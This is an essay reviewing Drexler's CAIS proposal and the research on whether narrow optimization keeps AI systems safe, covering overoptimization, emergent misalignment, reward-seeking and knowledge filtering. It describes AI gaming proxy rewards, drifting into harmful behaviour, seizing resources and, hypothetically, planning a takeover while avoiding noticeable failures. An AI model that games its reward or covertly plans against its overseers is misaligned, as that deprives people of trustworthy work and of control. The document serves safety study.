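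A time limit has a similar weakness. Drexler recounts that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve it by turning all the resources it can get into chess-playing hardware. Drexler answers that a bounded task gives a service no reason to do this, because the task would end before the extra resources made up for the time and effort of gathering them. Ngo asked Shah whether a service would seize more resources if it realized that they would help with its task. Shah said that it would, and that the hope was that it couldn't seize and use them before its time ran out. This hope is reasonable for a translator that has two seconds per sentence, but less so for a service that has a week and access to the internet, and it becomes less reasonable as systems get faster at acquiring resources.

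To make scores more complete, Drexler proposes that developers train AI systems to predict what people would approve of, using news, history, fiction, law, court records and crowdsourced attempts to fool the system. Other services could then consult these predictions before acting. Making such predictions requires broad knowledge, which is one reason he doesn't want to limit services' knowledge. The predictions would catch many harms that no engineer thought to list. For example, someone who asked for a cheap way to empty a building wouldn't get a plan to set fire to it.

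But he also says that criteria for approval may be "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, though they may be fairly simple for self-driving cars. He notes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. If no one has discovered that the residue is harmful, an excellent model of human approval would predict that people approve of the cleaning fluid.

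People can also check the results. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a mostly sympathetic review, considers an AI told to cure cancer. Without supervision, it might choose a solution people would reject, such as freezing the patients. Under CAIS, people would break the job into narrower tasks, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. The reviewer guesses that this might delay a cure by hours to months, and thinks most people would accept the delay. He gives about a 50% chance that CAIS and ordinary vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

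The benefit of checking also depends on the strength of the search. Suppose reviewers notice 99% of the harmful cleaning fluids, never reject a harmless one, and ask for a new search after each rejection. If each search covers ten candidates, about 0.1% of the fluids that pass are harmful. If each covers 1,000, 99.6% are. The reviewers are just as careful in both cases, but in the second so few harmless fluids reach them that the one that passes is nearly always a harmful fluid they missed.

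In the stronger search, they would reject about 100 fluids before passing one, and a sensible team would investigate long before then. This is the best argument for Drexler's picture of development as a continuing process of testing, user feedback and upgrades. The developers learn from repeated failures what is missing from the score. The process works less well if the harm takes ten years to appear, or if the first failure is a catastrophe.

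### Searching after training

Shah's main objection to this part of the report was about when the search takes place. Drexler separates learning from competence. In reinforcement learning, for example, a training system runs an agent many times and adjusts it, and the finished agent can then do its job without learning more. In that case, most of the search happens before anyone uses the service, and the developers can test the result.

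Shah replied that people who worry about such agents usually mean ones that learn or plan while in use. An agent could do this if developers train it to pick up new tasks quickly or let it keep learning after release. Even an agent with fixed weights could do it, if it can store notes and has learned to use them for planning.

Two years later, Shah found his own objection even more convincing. He pointed out that an AI could plan how to take over the world, work out which subjects the plan required and read about them. If the plan involved engineering a pandemic, for instance, it could learn genetics from textbooks. It wouldn't learn through failed takeover attempts, which people would notice, so by the time it did anything alarming, it might have good reason to expect success.

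This matters because the pressures Drexler describes act mostly during development. Training can remove a wasteful or harmful behavior only if the behavior appears in training and lowers the score there. Suppose the makers of the cleaning-fluid service test it on five design jobs, with 10 candidates for each. They have a 60% chance of seeing no harmful formula. If their customers then run it with 1,000 candidates, nearly every formula it delivers will be harmful, even though its objective and training are the same as they were in the tests.

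Drexler's emails answer this only in part. He repeated that optimization for a task constrains behaviour, and Shah agreed that this was true of the kind of optimization used in training at the time. But Shah thought people had a different ability, to enter an unfamiliar domain and quickly do well in it. He admitted he didn't understand this ability well, and suspected the classic fears about AI agents were about it. In 2019 it was mostly hypothetical for machines. AI agents now routinely search for hours while in use, so a defence of services has to cover that search as well as the search that produced the service.

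### Could the services be weak?

Making every service a weak optimizer would avoid all these problems, but Ngo's one-sentence summary of his objections to CAIS gives the main reason this is unattractive. More powerful services are harder to make sure are safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He supports the second half first with tasks that are hard to split between services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also thought that developers would get worse results if they insisted on building systems from parts whose roles people could understand, because systems trained as a whole were already outperforming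 systems assembled from hand-designed parts. And if many services need similar abilities, it may take less work to build those abilities once, in a single system.

The services would also need coordination, and Ngo imagines an overseer service that assigns work to the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to run for a very long time to see complex plans through, so its task is hard to call bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, raised a related worry about services that write plans. Companies would also be tempted to remove people from the process. If a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company could end up with a single system told to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and thinks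 it more relevant than other threats.

In emails to Shah, Drexler disputed the idea that unified agents have an advantage. He argued that developers could connect separate services using whatever mechanism lets a unified agent combine its abilities. He expected few direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so dividing the work between specialists would lose little. He also thought modular systems were usually more flexible than unified ones.

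Shah conceded that modular systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But he predicted that a single opaque system would eventually do better at any particular task, given enough data and computation. He expected modular systems to come first and unified ones to gradually replace them. He thought the unified systems might well still specialize in bounded tasks, in which case they wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans.

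Large language models have provided evidence for both sides. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In a 2023 retrospective, Drexler accepted that these models combine broad abilities in a single system, and that this significantly weakened his claim that unified agents would be more complex to build. But he noted that people mostly used the models in specific roles.

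In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler makes an economic case for specialist models. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, so the computation for one model with 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) could train 100 models with 50 billion each. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools and has access to 59 databases. He attributes the limited success of specialists so far to the cost of gathering expert knowledge and coordinating the models.

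None of these replies defends weak services. Drexler favors specialist models because they will do their own jobs better or more cheaply than a general one. If services were weak, the second half of Ngo's objection would apply fully, and they would hardly be comprehensive. Drexler therefore has to reject the first half, that more powerful services are harder to make safe. The cleaning-fluid example suggests that he can do so only where the score includes the harms. Chess programs have become far stronger without becoming any harder to make safe, because their moves on the board can't damage anything that the score leaves out.

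### What Drexler has written since

Drexler's later writing still doesn't argue for weak optimization. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) proposes that AI systems should work the way large organizations do. Some systems would draw up alternative plans, people would choose between them with the help of AI analysis, other systems would carry out specific tasks, and still others would monitor the results. The systems that act would have limits on their authority and resources, but not on their capability. Drexler writes, "In every role, the smarter the system, the better."

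Drexler has become more explicit about what can go wrong. In 2023, he observed that developers do optimize language models for speed and economy, as he had predicted. But more capable models also attract more demand, so companies run more copies, use more resources overall and cause more unintended effects. The charge for resources in his original argument applies to each service but does not limit the number of services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he warns that combining modules can create new risks, and that a model specialized in directing others could command enormous resources with minimal capabilities of its own. This resembles Ngo's worry about an overseer. Drexler proposes limiting what such a model knows by filtering its training data, and giving it only selective access to outside resources.

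Some of Drexler's later claims are too broad. A comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent work, quotes him as writing that "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". The commenter calls this false because many optimization problems involve finding a maximum, such as selling as many goods as possible. The commenter is right about optimization in general, but Drexler's statement holds when output is fixed and resources have a price. When output can grow, optimization can increase resource use, as when a company uses more electricity because it can sell ten times as much.

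Drexler's most important concession is in the 2025 essay, where he writes that his main concern is AI that becomes better and better at pleasing people, with catastrophic results, and that such harms come from "successfully optimizing for metrics we chose". Such a system directs its effort at its task and gets a high score by doing what the score rewards, but it causes harm that the score doesn't measure. Stronger optimization would make this harm worse, whereas his 2019 argument predicts the opposite for services that meet his conditions.

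The case for CAIS therefore depends on a hidden premise that the score is nearly complete, meaning that the search is too weak to find what is missing from it. Drexler states part of this premise when he calls for a penalty on unintended effects, but he doesn't say how anyone would know that the penalty covers enough. It probably doesn't have to cover much for a translator that runs for two seconds and can only write to a text box. For a service that designs chemicals or runs a company, developers would need either a far better score than any they have now or some protection that doesn't depend on the score, such as a weaker search, limits on what the service can affect, or people who can refuse the result.

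## Does optimizing a system for one task keep it narrow?

Optimizing a system for one task keeps it narrow only if broader abilities would lower its score and it can do the task well without them. AlphaFold fits this description, since its developers built it from scratch to predict protein shapes. Large language models mostly don't, because they have broad abilities before anyone optimizes them for a particular job. Drexler's comparison of optimized AI systems to race cars, which have no room for passengers, therefore suits systems like AlphaFold much better than large language models.

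### How cost can remove an ability

A neural network stores what it has learned in a fixed number of parameters. If it is too small to learn everything that would help with its task, training favors the abilities that raise its score most. A company that pays for computation every time someone uses its translator also has a reason to choose the smallest network that translates well, and a small network has little capacity for unrelated skills such as chess or chemistry.

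A charge for computation can discourage a system from reasoning at length about irrelevant things, but it doesn't necessarily remove knowledge the system isn't using. In an ordinary neural network, every parameter is used to produce every word, so a translator that also knows chess takes as much computation to run as one of equal size that doesn't. The company saves money only if it makes the network smaller.

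Developers often make networks smaller through distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. If all the examples come from one task, the small model lacks the capacity and the training data to learn much else. Such models are probably the strongest evidence for Drexler's prediction, although they are narrow largely because of the size and examples their developers chose.

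*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps explain when training removes a trait. In simplified experiments with small language models, it tested whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, predicts how traits change during reinforcement learning. In the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads or declines according to its covariance with success, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Traits became more common when they went along with high reward and rarer when they went along with low reward, closely matching the equation. A trait that never appeared in the model's outputs couldn't change.

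By this reasoning, selection removes an unneeded ability only if using it lowers the reward, and removal can take a long time if the penalty is small. Suppose half of a model's answers involve an unnecessary calculation. After a penalty for computation, these answers receive an average reward of 0.49, while the others receive 0.50. If each round of training scales each group's share of answers in proportion to its average reward, the share with the calculation takes about 230 rounds to fall from half to 1%. If the penalty is a thousandth as large, it takes about 230,000 rounds.

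Training can also damage an ability by accident. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a network trained on a new task often gets worse at an old one, because the training changes parameters that both tasks use. They call this catastrophic forgetting. It seems to support Drexler, since training on one task can make a system worse at others even when the system isn't penalized for using resources.

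However, a model may retain an ability it no longer shows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new examples, rarely alters the model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more training on a relevant task brings them back. A fine-tuned translator that loses every game of chess in a test may therefore still have the chess knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

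### Specialists and general models

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads that energy over very many. They point to negative transfer, in which tasks learned together compete for space in the network or pull its parameters in opposite directions. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best for every problem. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They think it highly unlikely that an AI built both to do this and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

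Goldfeder and colleagues present no experiments, and the theorem doesn't settle much because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about overlap a great deal. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also count it as specialization when a general model sends each query to a specialized part of its network. That may be a fair description of how such models work, but anyone worried about what the model could do would still have to consider all the parts.

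They want AI that can quickly learn any important task, not AI that stays narrow, and they propose measuring it by how fast it acquires new skills. A protein specialist that could become an expert in cyberattacks within a week would do well on this measure, but it could stop being narrow just as quickly.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a fairly direct comparison between a specialist, o1-ioi, and a later, more general model, o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) by giving its reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and the procedure grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups using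 a learned score and penalties for errors, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI used no such procedure with o3. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the model the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 of the contest's 600 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
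|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Engineers' procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used | 395.64 |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 149 points higher because the contest's own grader could identify the correct programs. So o1-ioi could already write many of the programs it needed, but the engineers' proxy for correctness often failed to select them.

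The specialization still helped. On Codeforces, a programming contest site with chess-like ratings, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure to 2214. Then o3 reached 2724 without the procedure. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to check its faster programs against simple, slow ones it also wrote, and this checking replaced part of what the engineers had designed by hand.

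This wasn't a controlled test of generality, because OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning and the version that took the IOI problems also had more recent training data. An o3 specialized in the same way as o1-ioi might have done even better. The study shows that one generation of progress in general models can outweigh a lot of work on a specialized model. It doesn't show whether o1-ioi had become worse at other things, because OpenAI reported o1-ioi's results only for programming contests.

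Developers continue to specialize models for these contests. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general model. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a fuller specialization, with selected problems, synthetic examples, reinforcement learning and repeated refinement of each answer. These systems are language models with extra training, extra search or both, and developers who add programming skill this way have no particular reason to remove a model's other abilities.

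### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

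The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code presented as educational. The second result suggests that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that training on unexplained insecure code makes the model more like an assistant that doesn't mind harming its users, and such an assistant would behave badly in other conversations too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training.

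Qwen2.5-Coder's developers had specialized it for programming, but it still had general behaviour unrelated to code that training on the insecure examples could corrupt.

The fine-tuning examples included no general questions, so training neither rewarded nor penalized toxic answers to them. Optimizing for a narrow task produced new behaviour outside it without affecting the score, whereas Drexler expects optimization to strip away behaviour that doesn't serve the task. Penalizing computation wouldn't have helped, since a toxic answer needn't take more computation than a polite one.

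This evidence applies to models that were already broad. A network trained only on computer code couldn't give toxic relationship advice, because it couldn't give relationship advice at all. Developers who want the narrowness Drexler describes might therefore need to train a new network from scratch. They have little incentive to do so when an existing general model will learn the same task faster.

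### Varied training and reward-seeking

The general models that developers start from have usually been trained on many tasks, each scored in its own way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Training variety may be one such pressure, favouring strategies that work across many environments. An example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on that, whatever the task.

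Suppose developers train a system on 10,000 episodes, split evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are ten environments, and ten episodes if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so practice in one can help in the others. If a tenth of the benefit carries over, this habit gets the equivalent of 1,900 episodes with ten environments and about 1,000 with a thousand. Going from ten environments to a thousand therefore cuts practice at the local trick by 99%, but cuts practice at working out what the grader rewards by less than half.

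*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides an AI system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and assumes that either kind can eventually reach a perfect score. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking tends to win if it gives the system an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and this relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

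*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task, which is probably false. One reader objected that the model leaves out the resources each skill requires. If reward-seeking can replace a thousand local tricks, it may be the most efficient way to get a high score. If it works only on top of those tricks, it uses extra resources, and training should eliminate it.

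That objection applies to Drexler's argument. He expects that pressure to save resources will produce specialized systems. It might do so when a system has one task, but when a system has a thousand, the same pressure could favour one general strategy over a thousand specialized ones.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement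 learning, and found no such increase. The o3 result therefore may not hold for every model. Both studies compared stages of training, so neither tests the effect of adding more environments without adding computation.

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, task breadth and optimization power interact during training. Adding tasks without adding computation weakens the optimization for each task, but concentrates more of it on whatever the tasks have in common. Even if every task is bounded, they might share a grader, and the goal of getting a high score from that grader has no obvious limits in space or time. A reward-seeker isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward. But developers who trained one model to provide a thousand narrow services couldn't assume that its objective was equally narrow.

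### Removing knowledge on purpose

Optimizing a system for a task doesn't reliably narrow it, so developers may have to narrow it deliberately. Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposed a way to do this for AI systems that can improve themselves. MDL stands for minimum description length. Unlike the usual kind of distillation, Drexler's aims to preserve a system's ability to learn while discarding what it has learned.

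First, a capable AI would rewrite itself as the smallest system that could still learn a wide range of subjects. This system should lack vocabulary and facts, which take up a lot of space and which it can learn later. It should also lack plans for acting in the outside world, because a general learner doesn't need the specific information they contain. Developers would then teach each copy only what it needed for its job, a practice Drexler calls knowledge metering. They could distil the finished specialists again to remove their ability to learn, or restart them from a saved copy after each task to keep them from accumulating information.

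This proposal fixes a weakness in the argument about penalizing computation. A penalty on computation doesn't affect knowledge that a system isn't using, but a penalty on size applies to everything it stores. An AI might try to hide a plan inside a component that its task requires. Drexler answers that distillation could build a compact replacement for that component without anyone having to understand the original. He also wants developers to start from a version of the AI that has shown no problems, so that it has no reason to resist.

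It is hard to separate the ability to learn from knowledge. Drexler points out that infants learn a language though they are born knowing no words. But language models acquire much of their ability to learn new tasks by training on huge amounts of text, and it isn't clear how much of that ability they would have without the text's content. The proposal describes no experiment to test this. Drexler also acknowledges that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday knowledge about the world.

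O'Brien and colleagues tested a simpler method, removing a subject from the data before training begins. They wanted language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they listed technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

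O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the removed subjects, the filtered models did no better than chance when shown each possible answer on its own. The researchers had to choose these questions carefully because someone who knew nothing could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer.

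The filtering was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from biology texts relevant to the removed subjects. Even after 10,000 training steps, the models had not learned the material well. Filtering provided more than ten times as much resistance to this fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, though, so a determined group could try it for longer.

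Unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the network, while harmless text still does. In ordinary tests it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents might accidentally remove the safeguard. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities.

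Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering, which is that it stopped models from using information in passages they were given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, which they wrote with the help of another AI model, and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could read and use information they had never learned.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
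|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no help | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subjects | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Holds about as well as filtering |
| A passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological weapons to the training data, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. The false information gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores, perhaps because it taught them to recognize the style of a correct answer.

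The results with passages support Shah's objection that an AI could look up whatever a plan required. Filtering limits what a model knows when its training ends, but a model with a search engine can learn more while it works. Developers who want to limit its knowledge would also have to control what it can read. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could do this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology, which would be a modest form of Drexler's knowledge metering. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download.

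Filtering probably works best for subjects that depend on specialized facts, which are concentrated in a small share of documents. Knowledge of how to deceive people would be much harder to remove, because it appears in novels, news reports and ordinary conversations. The experiments also used fairly small models. A stronger system might work out some of the missing biology from what the filter left in, so better reasoning alone could broaden its knowledge.

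## What happens when the task stays fixed and the search gets stronger?

When a system optimizes a proxy objective harder on the same task, the results people want usually improve at first, but past some point they often get worse while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it can happen without any change in the system's task, what it knows or what it can affect.

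### The overoptimization curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the real quality of a language model's answers changes as optimization against a reward model increases. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would rate higher. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The prompts and the proxy stayed the same while the amount of optimization changed.

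Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, and set the original model's gold score to zero. The gold score then closely followed one of two curves:

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, a is how fast the gold score rises at first, and b is how strongly further optimization lowers it.

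For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the first curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. Best-of-N sampling reaches d = 2 with about 147 candidates. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rose roughly linearly with d, so the table uses 1.2d for the proxy score.

| Candidates (N) | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
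| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Going from 147 candidates to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain, but a developer who saw only the proxy score would think the answers were still improving. The true score would fall back to zero at d = a/b = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates, and searching further would give worse results than not searching.

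The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently than the best-of-N curve, because log d grows slowly. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data for up to about 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

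The proxy differs from the true score because of two kinds of error, one of which is noise. The highest score is probably partly due to luck, just as the winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy as the search gets stronger, but it never falls. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the fall in the second half of the curve.

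The other kind of error appears when the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is the main cause of the fall.

### When the fall comes later, or never

Larger proxies withstood optimization better, with b falling smoothly as their size increased. Halving b in the example would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

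Making the optimized model larger had little effect on when the fall began. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were already better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, but the result suggests that overoptimization depends on how strongly the search optimizes the proxy, and not simply on how capable the model is.

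Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data a given amount of optimization needs. They used a newer gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain in the true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. More optimization helps until K is about as large as log M. After that, the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are good, and a stronger search risks overoptimizing. In the experiments, the best gold score followed the predicted dependence on M closely.

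Doubling the comparisons raises log M by 0.69 nats, or one bit. Doubling the candidates in best-of-N sampling also adds about one bit. So a search over twice as many candidates needs roughly twice as much data about what people want, just as the cleaning-fluid service needed a more complete score for a larger search. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

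The true score doesn't always fall as the search gets stronger. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions, the true score in best-of-N sampling has at most one turning point as N, the number of candidates, grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees the true score rise and then start to fall therefore shouldn't expect more candidates to raise it again.

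### Rare but enormous errors

The damage can be much worse if the proxy sometimes makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height isn't, so two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall.

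In the same way, if errors are heavy-tailed and quality isn't, an answer with a huge proxy score is probably an ordinary answer with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, as selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to what it was without selection. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises indefinitely.

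Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor warning sign. If a reward model overrates one answer in 100 million by 10,000 points, and training makes this answer appear once in a thousand, the average proxy score rises by 10 points. But 99.9% of the answers are as good as before, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. A heavy-tailed proxy has even rarer and larger errors, which could raise the average by the same 10 points with even less KL divergence. This is why Kwa and colleagues doubt that limiting KL divergence is enough by itself.

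The two open reward models they tested don't seem to have this problem, since their scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed, and its experiments had to add heavy-tailed errors artificially.

That isn't enough to make strong optimization safe, because the reassuring proof also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that errors among the best answers cause most of the harm. A proxy that is wrong only about those answers can look acceptable under light optimization, then fail badly as optimization increases. Testing a reward model on ordinary answers could easily miss these errors.

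### More candidates at run time

In a study of reward hacking in robot control, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied only how many candidate movements were generated for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to do 60 household-style tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without hitting obstacles or people's hands. Every few steps, a model proposed N short movements. A second program, the verifier, predicted the result of each and scored it on safety and progress, weighted equally. The arm then carried out the highest-scoring movement. The researchers deliberately gave the verifier flaws, such as misjudging the positions of objects or how strongly the arm responds to commands.

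| | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, flawed verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, searching harder helped even with a flawed verifier, but it missed most of the safety benefit a perfect verifier would have provided. Results on some tasks got worse. On the hardest tasks involving people, with a verifier that overestimated the arm's response, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In one task with a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50, although the arm completed the task every time. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and the banana figures come from only ten attempts at each setting, so these results may exaggerate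 it.

The evidence about the cause is stronger. The researchers tested the same saved situations with a rule that rejected every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The rule still picked an unsafe movement 95 times when choosing from 5 candidates and 161 times when choosing from 75. The verifier had scored all of these movements as safe, so applying its predictions more strictly could not have caught them.

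Language models show a similar pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N passes a threshold. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. They also designed a more cautious selection rule that stopped raising the proxy score after a certain point, and its accuracy didn't fall as candidates were added. The harm therefore comes from always choosing the highest-scoring candidate, not from generating many candidates.

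*SimHack* (2026) analysed 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. Detectable reward hacking began earlier in training when the model made more attempts at each problem.

### Longer reasoning

Modern language models can also search by reasoning for longer before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduced tasks on which it makes them less accurate. One question described having an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length on questions with five distractions, it was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. OpenAI's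 o3 was more stable, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

Longer reasoning may go with lower accuracy partly because models reason longer when they are confused. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when the researchers assigned it more reasoning, but when it set the length itself, its longer attempts were less accurate.

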